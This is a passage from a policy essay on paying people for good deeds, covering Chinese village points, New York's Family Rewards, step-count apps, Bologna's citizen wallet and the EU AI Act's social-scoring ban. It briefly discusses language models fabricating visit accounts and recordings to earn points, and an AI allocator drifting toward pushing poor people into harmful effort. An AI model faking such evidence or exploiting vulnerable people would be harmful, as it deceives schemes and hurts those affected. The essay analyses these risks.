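The Nancheng subdistrict office (2022) in Chongqing banned "favour points" and "connection points", and suggested sending inspectors from one village to score another. The ban shows that officials expected favouritism, but not that it happened. Stronger evidence comes from Longshan, where connections to the organisers helped people get the highest scores. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground* adds that volunteer hours were supposed to separate the low-scoring community activities from the high-scoring city ones, but the organisers applied this standard flexibly.

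Meilin has a promising way to reduce this problem. Besides earning points from the village, residents can offer each other points for help. One offered 600 for information about a missing ginger cat, and another offered 300 for two Covid tests left outside the door. The person who needs help gives up their own points for it, so they have a reason to make sure they get it. If the council gave Mr Holm a monthly allowance of points, he could decide whether Ines's visit had been worth some of them. They could still fake a visit and share the proceeds, but he couldn't then spend the same points on a real one.

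### Officials who game their own schemes

Rural officials also fabricate data, as did officials in the social credit bureaucracy that Liu studied. In *Technology, institutions, and culture*, Zhan, Ma and Sun (2026) blame rigid appraisals for the fabrication in a town in Hubei province. A fake good deed can therefore suit both the villager who gets the points and the official who has to report that people are taking part.

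The rules can also protect the people who write them. In Xinqi, villagers can lose points for criticising things in public, or for saying in a monthly appraisal that they are dissatisfied with the village committees' performance. This makes the committees' approval ratings almost worthless as a measure of what villagers think. City officials have also used scores to discourage complaints, for example through Meritown's penalties for petitioning.

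Gaming the scores by changing the rules is particularly hard to detect from the data because every entry can be accurate, whereas a forged certificate is false and may be discovered. The council could raise its warmth scores by telling the model to score more generously, and the records would make it look as if Ines and her neighbours had become kinder.

### AI as a forger and a detective

AI could make checking claims much cheaper. A system could flag 70 hours as a lot of work for one marathon, ask for the volunteer's shifts and compare them with other records of where the person was. It could do this for every certificate, whereas a ministry can only make spot checks. Family ties also wouldn't bias its checks, as they can when local people do the checking.

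But cross-checking only works if the records are independent. If the marathon's organisers had entered the false 70 hours in their own database, a model checking that database would have made the same mistake as the reporter's imaginary university. Villages might also struggle to supervise a complicated system. China Daily cites 2025 data showing that 31.1 percent of village officials could barely use office software.

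AI also makes evidence easier to fake. The website that forged certificates in 2017 only had to fill in a template. A language model can write a different, believable account of every visit and a thank-you letter from each old person, and other tools can generate photographs and voices. Ines could give the council's app a fabricated recording of a warm conversation with Mr Holm.

There is a lack of well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 in which people used AI to fake good deeds for points, or in which a scheme used it to catch them. Some simple arithmetic at least shows what a checker would have to achieve. Suppose a fake visit earns €12, costs k in trouble to produce, and has a probability d of detection, in which case the person gets nothing and pays a fine F. Faking pays if

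12(1 − d) − dF > k.

If there is no fine and a fake takes no effort to make, cheating is profitable unless the checker catches every fake. With a €50 fine, the checker must catch about 11 percent of fakes to make cheating unprofitable if each takes €5 worth of effort, and about 19 percent if AI reduces that effort to nothing. A decent checker could probably do that, so a scheme that fines people could still work even if fakes become easier to make.

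Some honest people will also be fined. If 50 of every 1,000 visits are fake, and the checker catches 80 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 2 percent of the real visits, it will flag 40 fake visits and 19 real ones. About a third of the flagged visits will be real. Families in Dongguan who challenged their points could list dates, tasks, hours and witnesses on a form. Ines has only one witness, who is 84 and may not remember which Sunday the visit was.

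An AI judge could help with the multitask problem by scoring care as well as litter-picking, so the council would not have to reward only what was easy to count. But the same problem would reappear within each visit. If the model detected warm phrases better than patience, visitors would have a reason to talk more and listen less. This would be much harder to catch than a forged recording, because the visit and the conversation would both be real.

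### Cheating in schemes that people cannot refuse

How bad it is to game a scheme depends partly on whether people chose to join it. In 2019, a town in Chongqing introduced points that villagers could earn only if they applied in writing to join (Sanyuan town, 2019). Someone who does that and then invents good deeds is simply cheating. Students who buy certificates also have little excuse, because they can apply for a scholarship without one, and a fake may take the money from a more deserving student.

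Xuexi Qiangguo is different because many employers, universities and local governments required people to use it. Liang and colleagues count paying for fake study among the ways that users resisted propaganda and punishment. Others used the app to watch television dramas or learn Spanish. Some users were probably just lazy or busy, and we can't tell which ones from their use of a bot. But nobody lost much when a civil servant used a bot to get credit for reading the news, and cheating let her keep her job and have her evening free.

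Some village schemes are also hard to refuse. Jiande's agriculture bureau planned to link each household's points to its welfare benefits and its share of the profits from collective property. Villagers are entitled to those profits as members of the collective, so the scheme could take away something they already had. In *The Joint Liability Mechanism in Building Rural Integrity*, Yin (2022) finds that scores that hold relatives responsible for each other's conduct can be effective because family ties are strong, but that some villages penalise people too widely, on a weak legal basis and at the expense of their rights as members. Under such a scheme, a woman may exaggerate her volunteering to make up for her brother's offence and protect her children's income.

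Volunteering in Dongguan was officially optional, but some parents may have felt they had no real choice if a school place depended on it. That pressure can make faking hours easier to excuse, but it would still have been unfair to other families competing for the same places.

People under pressure may also fake their agreement. One villager in Xinqi told researchers, "Even if I don't completely agree, I still follow the rules," explaining that people might otherwise think the villager didn't support the collective. The village's records would show a resident in good standing without anyone having forged them.

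## Cash for good habits in New York, Canada and Singapore

In 2007, New York City began offering poor families money for sending their children to school, going to the dentist and working full time. A Canadian app and a health campaign in Singapore later rewarded people for walking. All three schemes were voluntary, and members who did badly received no reward but lost no points or rights.

Ines's council wants to reward people for helping others, but most of the acts rewarded in these schemes benefited the person paid or their family. As with vaccination, this gave the organisers less reason to worry about motives. But offering to pay people to look after themselves can suggest that they would not otherwise bother. Critics on both the left and the right made this objection in New York, where only poor people were offered the money.

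### New York's 22 rewards

New York City officials modelled their programme, Family Rewards, on a Mexican one that paid poor families if their children stayed in school and the family got preventive health care. Private foundations covered the cost. MDRC, a non-profit research organisation, helped design the programme and then evaluated it. *New York City's First Conditional Cash Transfer Program* (Riccio and Miller, 2016) describes a trial with about 4,800 families and 11,000 children in six of the city's poorest areas. A lottery gave half the families access to the rewards for three years, and the other half served as a comparison group.

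Riccio, Dechausay and colleagues (2013), in *Conditional Cash Transfers in New York City*, set out what the programme paid for:

| Conduct | Reward |
|---|---|
| Attending 95 percent of school days | $25 a month, or $50 in high school |
| Doing well or improving in annual maths and English tests (younger pupils) | $300 to $350 per test |
| Earning 11 course credits in a year (high school) | $600 |
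| Passing a state subject exam (high school) | $600 each, for up to five |
| Taking a practice college-entrance test (high school) | $50, up to twice |
| Graduating from high school | $400 |
| Getting a library card | $50 |
| Parents meeting teachers or going over test results | $25 each time |
| Keeping up health insurance | $20 or $50 a month per parent, and the same again if all the children had it |
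| Having an annual medical check-up | $200 per person |
| Going to a follow-up visit that a doctor recommended | $100 per person |
| Having a toddler's development assessed on a doctor's advice | $200 |
| Having a dental check-up | $100, up to twice a year |
| Working full time | $150 a month |
| Taking a course or job training | Up to $3,000 over three years |

The average family earned about $8,700 from the programme over the three years, and the top fifth earned more than $13,000. The top earners tended to have larger families, which gave them more chances to earn. But the parents were also better educated and more likely to have jobs, and interviews suggested that they coped better with the paperwork. So although the programme was for disadvantaged families, it tended to pay more to those who were less disadvantaged.

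Miller, Riccio and colleagues (2015) report in *Testing a conditional cash transfer program in the U.S.* that over 90 percent of parents knew about the attendance reward, but only 27 percent knew that it required 95 percent attendance. About 60 percent thought the programme paid for good behaviour in school, which it did not. People can't aim for a threshold they don't know about, and an AI allocator that kept revising its rules could make this problem worse.

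### Less poverty but little change in behaviour

Family Rewards reduced poverty while it lasted. In its third year it raised the average family's income by $353 a month, or about 22 percent, and reduced the number of families who were short of food. Most of the gain disappeared when the payments stopped, because few parents had started to earn more.

The rewards had much less effect on what people did, partly because many families already did what the programme paid for. After 18 months, 93 percent of parents who could earn $200 for a medical check-up had had one in the past year, compared with 92 percent of parents in the comparison group. The programme could have paid out $18,600 per 100 parents for one or two extra check-ups, and that difference may be due to chance.

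The check-up reward was almost a complete waste as an incentive, but it still helped poor families, who needed the money whether or not it changed their behaviour. An allocator designed to change behaviour as cheaply as possible would cut the reward and make these families poorer. The organisers did something similar before the third year, when they dropped several rewards to simplify the programme and lower its cost. The average family's earnings from the programme fell by several hundred dollars.

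MDRC and the city then tried a revised version in the Bronx and in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1,200 families in each. *Effects of a Modified Conditional Cash Transfer Program in Two American Cities* (Miller, Miller and colleagues, 2016) reports that the new version had eight rewards instead of 22, paid them monthly, and limited the school rewards to high-school students. Advisers also helped each family plan how to earn more, although only a quarter of the adults in Memphis met their adviser more than once.

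| Outcome | Original: without rewards | Original: change with rewards | Revised: without rewards | Revised: change with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families in poverty | 68% | −12 points | 78% | −5 points |
| Parents with two dental check-ups in a year | 34% | +12 points | 23% | +14 points |
| Students who finished high school on time | 48% | +1 point* | 63% | 0 points* |
| Parents in officially recorded jobs | 53% | −1 point* | 52% | −3 points |

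*This difference could easily be due to chance.

The increase in dental visits is the most convincing change in behaviour because it appeared in both trials. But it relies on what parents told interviewers, and Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programmes, warns that people who receive rewards have a reason to report good results. Parents in the original trial were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had a job, but official records showed no such increase. Some of the unrecorded jobs were probably real, since many were in child care, which employers often don't report.

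The schooling results were disappointing. In the original trial, children who joined in fourth or seventh grade did no better at school. Among ninth-graders who already read well, 82 percent graduated within six years, nearly 10 percentage points more than similar students without rewards. The researchers had planned to compare students by their earlier test results, which makes a fluke less likely. But students who were good at maths showed no clear gain in graduation, and the revised programme did not help even the stronger students. Miller and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains were not very robust.

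Paying for some good habits may also have weakened the incentive for others. Over three years, parents in the revised programme had recorded earnings about $2,000 lower than those in the comparison group, or about a third of the $6,240 the average family received in rewards. The reduction in recorded work was mostly in Memphis. Parents who could earn money from check-ups and their children's exams may have felt less need to find a job, even though the programme also paid for full-time work.

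### Whether the money made school less interesting

About two years after joining the original trial, while rewards were still available, high-school students rated statements about why they did their homework, such as "I do homework because I enjoy it", on a four-point scale. Payment did not reduce their intrinsic motivation overall, according to HuffPost (2012).

The average may hide opposite effects. In *How school quality affects the success of a conditional cash transfer program*, Wolf, Aber and Morris compared students by the quality of their school, measured by exam results, attendance, spending and how safe students felt. Payment increased intrinsic motivation in the weaker schools and reduced it in the relatively better ones. Wolf and colleagues suggest that students in schools where doing well was unusual may have taken the reward as a sign that school was valuable. The fall in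 the better schools fits the evidence from Senegal and Zurich that people with strong motives respond worst to payment, or at least gain least from it.

Relying on this pattern would be risky. Even schools in the top third had a graduation rate of only 71 percent, so the study included few students at very good schools. When Miller, Riccio and colleagues used a different measure of school quality, they found that the programme's effects on ninth-graders' progress did not vary with that measure.

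Attendance is a better measure of whether the payments did lasting harm. Among the ninth-graders who read well, the rewards raised the share with 95 percent attendance by 9 to 13 percentage points in each of the three paid years. The following year, that share was still 5 points higher than in the comparison group, though the difference could be due to chance. If payment had destroyed these students' wish to attend, they should have fallen behind the comparison group.

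The programme also changed how students spent their free time. In the weakest third of schools, the share who spent most of it on homework and other academic activities rose from 9 to 20 percent, while the share who spent most of it with friends and family, on the phone or texting fell from 36 to 26 percent. Most parents would probably welcome this, but Family Rewards paid nothing for time with friends, and a council that wanted to improve young people's lives as a whole would also have to count the loss of that time.

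### What the payments implied about poor people

*Patronizing the Poor*, a conservative critique in City Journal, argued that paying $50 for a library card insulted the thousands of poor children who already spent their afternoons in libraries. It also objected to paying parents for their children's school attendance, arguing that failing to send a healthy child to school should count as neglect. A commentary from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, complained that the city was treating poor New Yorkers as unable to recognise their own interests without quick cash.

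Critics on the left thought the scheme blamed poor people for being poor. Margy Waller, a former adviser to President Clinton, told Gotham Gazette (2007) that it reinforced the idea that people could end poverty by working harder and behaving better. Others argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *NYC Antipoverty Program Seeks to Change Behaviors* (2007) that the emphasis on personal behaviour ignored causes of poverty such as the economy.

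According to Riccio and colleagues, the designers reasoned that people often give too little weight to distant benefits, and that a reward now can make up for that. Money also helps with practical obstacles, such as the cost of transport or unpaid time off work for an appointment. Their case did not depend on poor people being irresponsible. The designers also appealed to reciprocity, the principle that people should do something in return for public support. Many American benefits already follow this principle by requiring work.

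J. Lawrence Aber, one of the researchers who studied the programme's teenagers, also told NYU Alumni Magazine (2010) that the wealthy and the middle class already get incentives through tax breaks, so it made no sense to exclude the poor. CEPR, a think tank, likewise pointed out that tax relief for homeowners is conditional. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks incentives are inherently demeaning. But homeowners can get mortgage tax relief without proving that their children went to school. Family Rewards checked how poor people raised their children and looked after their health, which would understandably feel more insulting.

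The results support parts of both sides' arguments. Most parents in the comparison group already had health insurance and regular check-ups, more than the designers had expected, so the critics were right that many families needed no persuading. Dental care was harder to get, because many dentists refused patients with public insurance, and families who wanted a cheap clinic had to find one and sometimes pay a small fee. The $100 may therefore have worked as the designers had hoped, by covering the cost and making up for the trouble of going. The city might also have helped by making dentists easier to reach, which is closer to the view of the critics on the left.

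Families did not seem to resent the programme. In interviews at the end of the original trial, they said they were grateful to have taken part, and parents in the revised version reported being more satisfied with their lives than those without rewards. But people may be glad of extra money and still dislike the conditions. To separate their feelings about the money from their feelings about the conditions, researchers would have needed another group that received the same money unconditionally.

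The few studies elsewhere that made this comparison found that both kinds of payment helped children's schooling, and that conditions tended to increase the effect. But in New York, some children who were too young to earn school rewards when their families joined were, by the sixth year, 5 to 6 percentage points more likely than similar children in the comparison group to do well in English and maths tests. Riccio and Miller treat this result as exploratory, and it may mean that having more money at home did more good than being paid for results.

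### Step goals in Canada and Singapore

Carrot Rewards and Singapore's National Steps Challenge were open to people of all incomes, so neither implied that poor people in particular needed to be paid to behave well. Carrot was a private company's app, supported by Canada's public health agency. According to *Long-term usage of a commercial mHealth app*, users earned loyalty points for walking and answering health quizzes, and spent them on things like cinema tickets, flights and petrol.

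According to *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity*, the Carrot app set each user's daily goal 10 percent above their median daily steps over the previous 30 days. Someone with a median of 5,000 steps therefore had a goal of 5,500. Users earned 4 Canadian cents each day they reached their goal, or C$14.60 if they did so every day for a year. Two people could also team up and earn 40 cents a week if they met at least 10 of their 14 daily goals between them.

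This rule needed only simple arithmetic, although BetaKit (2019), a Canadian technology news site, called Carrot an "AI-powered platform". The rule tailored the goal to each person but kept the payment the same, so an office worker who barely walked and a keen runner could both earn 4 cents for doing a little more than usual.

The rule could still pay people who had not changed their habits. Suppose one person walks 5,000 steps every day, and another walks 3,000 on 16 days of the month and 8,000 on the other 14. The first person has a goal of 5,500 and earns nothing unless they walk more. The second has a median of 3,000 and a goal of 3,300, and earns 56 cents for walking the same amount as before.

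People who improve also make their own future rewards harder to earn. If the steady walker always meets the goal exactly, the seventh goal will be about 9,700 steps, for the same 4 cents. Walking less for a month would lower the goal again. People are unlikely to do that deliberately for such a small reward, but Ines might skip some visits to lower her usual number if the council paid her €12 for each visit above it. The Indian exercise trial avoided this problem by letting people choose their own targets.

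Singapore used the same thresholds for everyone. In the third season, from October 2017 to March 2018, participants earned 10 points for walking 5,000 steps in a day, 25 for 7,500 and 40 for 10,000, according to *Hourly step recommendations to achieve daily goals for working and older adults*. They could exchange the points for vouchers worth up to $35 and could get a free step tracker. Because the thresholds were fixed, nobody could get an easier target by walking less. But someone who already walked 10,000 steps a day earned the most points for no extra effort, while someone who went from 2,000 to 4,500 earned nothing.

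### How much more people walked

The third season in Singapore attracted 696,907 people, according to *Number of daily measurements needed to estimate habitual step count levels*. *Physical Activity Trends Among Adults in a National Mobile Health Program* analysed 411,528 of them and found an average increase of 1,437 steps a day. Two extra challenges, one based on a personal pledge and one for workplaces, came with further increases of 1,172 and 896 steps. Women and the oldest participants had the largest increases in the main programme.

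These are large increases for such a small reward, but participants also had a tracker, a target and, in some cases, colleagues who were taking part. The pledge was open only to people who had already completed all six reward levels, so its result is weak evidence of how it would affect everyone else. People may also have worn their trackers more often once steps earned points, which would raise the recorded total even if they walked no further.

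The evidence for Carrot has similar weaknesses. *Evaluating the Carrot Rewards App, a Population-Level Incentive-Based Intervention Promoting Step Counts* (Mitchell, White and colleagues, 2018) followed users for 12 weeks without a comparison group, so the weather or the novelty of the app could have affected the results. *Adding team-based financial incentives to the Carrot Rewards physical activity app* (Pearson, Prapavessis and colleagues, 2020) used matched groups over 24 weeks and found that the team reward increased daily steps. The matched groups make this better evidence, although having a walking partner may have had more effect than the 40-cent reward.

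Documented cases of people faking steps in the Singapore challenge are hard to find. A tracker can mistake other movements for walking, but few people would go to much trouble for $35 spread over five months. The Health Promotion Board's *National Steps Challenge Terms and Conditions* let the organiser change the rules at any time, with immediate effect, so the organiser could have responded quickly to a new form of cheating.

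### When the rewards stop

Carrot shut down on 19 June 2019 because it had run out of money. Carrot Rewards said in *Farewell from Carrot*, its message to users, that over a million Canadians were living "better and healthier" because of the app. That was roughly the number of users, many of whom may have walked no more than before. After the shutdown, the app could no longer record whether they kept walking.

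Miller, Riccio and colleagues found that few American studies of other health incentives had followed people for long, and that in those that had, the effects typically faded after the programme ended. This does not mean that payment crowded out people's motivation, because crowding out would leave them doing less than they did before the programme. If a reward takes someone from 5,000 steps a day to 6,000 and they later return to 5,000, it has failed to create a habit but has left them no worse off.

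## Bologna's citizen wallet and the European ban on social scoring

Carrot and the Singapore challenge mostly rewarded walking, but the "citizen wallet" that the Italian city of Bologna announced in March 2022 would reward several kinds of conduct. The app would give residents points for sorting their rubbish, taking public transport, managing their energy use well, using the city's culture card and not being fined by the municipal police. They could spend the points on rewards such as cultural activities and discounts from Tper, the bus company, and Hera, the local utility. *Bologna* (Beppe, 2022), a post on an Italian mailing list, reproduces these details from the newspaper Corriere di Bologna.

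Massimo Bugani, the member of the city's government behind the plan, compared it to collecting points at a supermarket. Joining would be voluntary, and people would consent by downloading the app. He wanted people who behaved well to see that they weren't losers and that the city rewarded what they did. This sounds partly like recognition, which raised more money than payment did when researchers repeated the Israeli charity collection.

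Beppe called the plan madness. Another contributor to the mailing list thought the plan treated a public administration like a company. That is a fair objection to the supermarket comparison, because a shopper who dislikes a loyalty card can shop elsewhere, while a resident can't easily switch to another city government. Someone else pointed out that the city would be rating voters who had no comparable power over it.

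In June 2022 Italy's data protection authority announced inquiries into Bologna's citizen wallet and similar schemes. According to LabParlamento's *Cittadinanza a punti altolà dal Garante privacy*, the authority feared "citizenship by points", in which profiling would have legal consequences that harmed people's rights. It also questioned Pollicino, a survey in which Bologna residents would share data on how they travelled and receive prizes from private companies. Vigorito (2023) uses the inquiries to examine the boundary between active citizenship and citizen scoring.

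The nearby town of Fidenza planned a much harsher scheme for its social housing tenants, a points card that would reward good conduct and penalize bad conduct, up to the loss of the tenancy. Rome's citizen wallet was far more modest. Its trial gave points only for buying bus and metro tickets without cash and for rating the city's online services, according to the German weekly Jungle World.

Bologna's main defence was that joining was voluntary. However, under recital 43 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, consent might not count as freely given when a public authority asks for it. The city's reply and the regulator's conclusions are hard to find in public records, so the case is better evidence of the regulator's concerns than of what the law allows. Evidence that the wallet came into use in the form Bugani described is also hard to find.

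### What the AI Act prohibits

The European Union has since passed the AI Act, whose Article 5(1)(c) bans some forms of social scoring. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 31* gives the reasons: such scoring may discriminate against people, exclude whole groups and violate human dignity. A practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
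2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time. It does so from their social behaviour or from personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
3. The resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment of a person or group.
4. The treatment takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

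Recital 12 of the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people from the definition of AI. A wallet that added ten points for every bus journey might therefore escape the ban, and a village record-keeper who wrote scores in a notebook would too. A model that judged how warmly Ines spoke to Mr Holm would count as AI.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret the other conditions broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes volunteering, going to cultural events, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, which covers much of what Bologna wanted to reward. A single rating from one specific situation would usually fall outside the ban. Scoring one of Ines's visits might therefore be lawful, but a running score of her Sundays would need closer examination.

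The council could not avoid the ban by asking an official to approve each payment, because the Commission says the AI's output only has to play a sufficiently important role in the treatment, not be its sole cause. Buying the scores from another organisation would not avoid the ban either. The ban also covers systems that could cause such treatment but have not yet done so.

The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

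| What the AI system does | What follows for people | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Scores residents' trustworthiness, counting too little volunteering and late library books against them | Low scorers lose public benefits and face more surveillance | Prohibited |
| Scores unemployed people, partly on marital status and chronic illness | Some miss out on state help with finding work | Prohibited |
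| Analyses unrelated bank data for a life insurer | Some pay more or can't get insurance | Prohibited |
| Tracks dangerous driving for a car insurer | Premiums rise in proportion to the risk | Allowed |
| Scores online shoppers on purchases and returns | Good customers get faster refunds | Allowed |

The example of the trustworthiness score closely resembles Meritown's scheme. A city is not allowed to use such a score to take benefits away from people who volunteer too little, but it could try to get the same result by offering the benefits only to people who volunteer enough.

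### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing it since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported in March 2026 that no regulator had announced action over social scoring. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined and how much, so a city might face a much smaller fine or none.

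The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording on social scoring. The amendment added two prohibitions, one on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and one on those that make child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The new wording bears on Bologna's defence that its wallet was voluntary. The prohibition on sexual images depends on whether the person consented, whereas the one on social scoring does not mention consent. *Chapter II*, a guide to the Act's prohibitions, likewise concludes that consent cannot make a banned practice lawful. Letting people opt in may still help a city show that its scheme is proportionate, but it could not make a scheme lawful if it met all the conditions of the ban.

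The amendment also postponed most duties for "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Their operators will need safeguards such as human oversight even if their scoring is lawful.

### Whether withholding a reward counts as bad treatment

Someone who never downloads Bologna's app still pays the ordinary bus fare. On this view, the city rewards other people without taking anything from that person, so there is no detriment. The reasons behind the ban also support this reading, because missing a discount hardly excludes anyone from society. If every missed bonus counted as bad treatment, a school prize for good conduct might need a legal defence. The Commission also acknowledges that AI scoring can bring benefits by steering people towards good behaviour.

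But the law bans "detrimental or unfavourable" treatment, and the Commission's guidelines distinguish the two. Detrimental treatment must harm someone, while unfavourable treatment only has to be worse than what other people get. According to the guidelines, the ban may also cover preferential treatment, such as rewards, because favouring some people means treating others less favourably. Their examples are employment support, housing and resettlement.

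This reasoning is most convincing when the benefit is scarce. Suppose a city has ten flats to give out and a family is eighth on the waiting list. Five families below them earn bonus points for volunteering and move ahead. The family is now thirteenth and gets no flat, though the city has not deducted any points from them.

The same thing can happen with money. Suppose a council divides €10,000 a month among 100 residents in proportion to their points. If everyone has 10 points, each person gets €100. If half of them then double their points, there are 1,500 points in total and each is worth €6.67. The residents who doubled their points get about €133, while those who behaved as before get about €67, a third less than they used to, because their neighbours earned more points. Fixed prices, like Ines's €8 and €12, avoid this as long as the budget lasts.

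Even without scarcity, a city can present a penalty as a reward. If it raised all bus fares by 25 percent and then gave high scorers a 20 percent discount, high scorers would pay the old fare and everyone else would pay more. A judge would need to ask what people would have received without the scheme. The Commission makes a similar comparison for the online shop, where customers without privileges can still use the standard returns process. This comparison is probably the most useful guide for designers of reward schemes, though less so for a new benefit that never had a standard version.

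A scheme that only gives rewards can still fall under the ban, but only if the unfavourable treatment it causes is disproportionate, unjustified or in an unrelated context. The importance of the benefit matters mainly for proportionality. For example, losing a home for not recycling would be disproportionate, whereas missing a discount of a few euros on a theatre ticket is a minor consequence.

It is harder to say when two contexts are unrelated. A council could argue that it collects data on visits in order to pay for visits, so the contexts are always related. If this argument worked for any data a scheme was set up to collect, a government could score people's whole lives by declaring that this was the purpose. The Commission seems to reject that, because it also objects to using data in ways that lead to generalised surveillance.

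Its examples are not entirely consistent, though. It lists priority for resettlement as a reward that the ban may cover, but elsewhere allows resettlement decisions based partly on how well refugees obeyed camp rules. It treats such data as relevant if the authorities follow migration law. Many people would see little connection between obeying camp rules and needing a new home. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the European Commission says that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

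### A wallet, a housing list and an income supplement

If Bologna launched its wallet today with an AI system doing the scoring, most of the rewards would be small and other residents would keep the normal service. Giving regular bus passengers cheaper bus tickets would be easy to defend, since the data and the reward concern the same service. The single wallet would be harder to defend because it would let a parking fine affect what someone pays for the theatre. That looks like unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, and the law does not also require the treatment to be serious. The city could reduce the legal risk by keeping separate points for transport, energy and culture, and by leaving out fines, which already punish the offence.

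A housing list that used AI to give priority to good volunteers would probably be illegal, because other applicants would lose their places over data unrelated to their need for housing. An AI system could more safely rank people by overcrowding, disability and time spent waiting. Fidenza's card is a harder case because some conduct, such as damaging a flat, is clearly relevant to a tenancy. But an AI version that ended tenancies over minor misconduct would probably fail the proportionality test.

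Whether the ban would cover an AI-paid income supplement depends on how much of people's lives the system scores. Suppose a city paid adults up to €300 a month based on a model's rating of their behaviour at home, online and in their neighbourhood. This would be close to the Commission's example of a government that rates people's social interactions, online activities, purchases and punctuality in paying bills, where low scorers struggle to travel, borrow, rent and find work. The city could reply that its low scorers would only miss out on extra money. That argument would weaken as people came to rely on the supplement for rent, and it would not address the objection to surveillance.

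Ines's payments are easier to defend if the council scores only her visits to Mr Holm and uses the scores only to pay her for those visits. The legal risk would rise sharply if the council later used her warmth score to decide whether she deserved a council flat.

The ban therefore pushes designers towards narrow schemes, which protects people from having their whole lives scored. But narrow schemes make the multitask problem worse, because people have more reason to move their effort from unpaid good deeds to paid ones. A council could reduce this problem by scoring more of what people do, but that would bring it closer to what the law prohibits. Small payments are probably the best compromise, since they draw less effort away from other good deeds and are easier to justify as proportionate. However, the Israeli and Swedish evidence suggests that small payments may also be the most likely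 to backfire.

### Other European limits on rewards

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act covers some harmful rewards that are not social scoring. It bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's examples include a toy that gives children digital rewards and praise for increasingly dangerous challenges, and a game that uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to keep children playing compulsively.

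An allocator that learned which rewards worked best on each person could drift in this direction without anyone intending it. If it found that unemployed people would neglect their health to earn visit bonuses, it might offer them more and more visits. The ban can apply to an effect that nobody planned, but only if the harm is significant. The Commission counts extreme poverty and temporary unemployment as relevant situations but not loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. The ban might still protect Mr Holm because of his age.

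Even when a scheme is lawful under the AI Act, people have rights under the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum describes two Court of Justice rulings on credit scores. In one, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. In the other, it held that people who ask about such decisions are entitled to meaningful information about how the system reached its result. Ines could use these rulings to ask why a visit earned €8 instead of €12. The answer would be good for fairness, but it might teach her which phrases to use next time.

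### UNESCO, the United States and China

The United Nations agency UNESCO said in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that governments and companies should not use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation is not legally binding and contains no test for telling social scoring from an ordinary reward scheme. China was a member of UNESCO when the agency adopted the text, but the United States was not.

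The United States has no general federal ban on social scoring. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and dispute reports about their character or way of life that companies use to decide on credit, insurance or jobs, but it does not stop a city from paying for good deeds. Since January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has banned government bodies, but not private companies, from using AI to give people social scores that may lead to certain kinds of bad treatment. Much of the ban's wording follows the European ban, including the phrase about "detrimental or unfavorable" treatment in an unrelated context, so Texas courts may also have to decide whether a missed reward counts as such treatment.

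China's national guidelines give local governments more freedom to reward residents than to punish them, as long as the evaluations concern credit. If volunteering counts as credit, a Chinese city can move a volunteer up a waiting list more easily than it can move someone else down, even though the people the volunteer passes also lose a place.

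## Experiments in which an AI system divides the money

Lawmakers in Brussels and Texas had little evidence about how people behave when an AI system decides what they receive. Some evidence comes from experiments in which people played for real money and software divided it among them. These are the closest tests so far of an AI allocator on real people, but the players gave coins to a fund rather than giving their time, as Ines does for Mr Holm on Sunday afternoons.

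### A referee trained to win votes

Most rules for sharing money start from somebody's idea of fairness. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, instead trained an AI system to find a rule that people would vote for. The researchers, mostly from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, recruited people in Britain and the United States to play an online investment game in groups of four. Each round had four steps:

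1. One player receives 10 coins. The other three receive the same amount as each other, between 2 and 10 coins.
2. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and how many to keep.
3. The fund grows by 60 percent.
4. A referee divides the fund among the four players.

Each group played ten rounds under one referee and ten under another, then voted on which should run a final paid game. Players learned how the referees worked only by playing, and did not know that an AI had designed one of the rules.

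If the referee shares the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4, a quarter of the 1.6 coins it becomes. The group does best if everyone gives, but each player earns more by keeping their coins. Other rules change this temptation. Suppose one player gives 5 of her 10 coins, two players give all 4 of theirs, and the last gives 1 of his 4. The fund grows from 14 coins to 22.4, and three simple rules would divide it like this:

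| Rule | Gave 5 of 10 | Gave 4 of 4 (each) | Gave 1 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| In proportion to the coins given | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 4.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |

With real players, contributions fell over time under equal shares and rose when each player's payout depended on how many coins they gave. When it depended on the fraction of their coins they gave, the poorer players soon gave more but the richest did not. The example suggests why, since the richest player puts in 5 coins and gets back about 4.

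Practising on real people would have been too slow and expensive for the AI. Koster and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to imitate players from earlier games, and used reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, to find a rule that won these simulated players' votes. A simulated player chose referee A over referee B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−1.4(a − b))),

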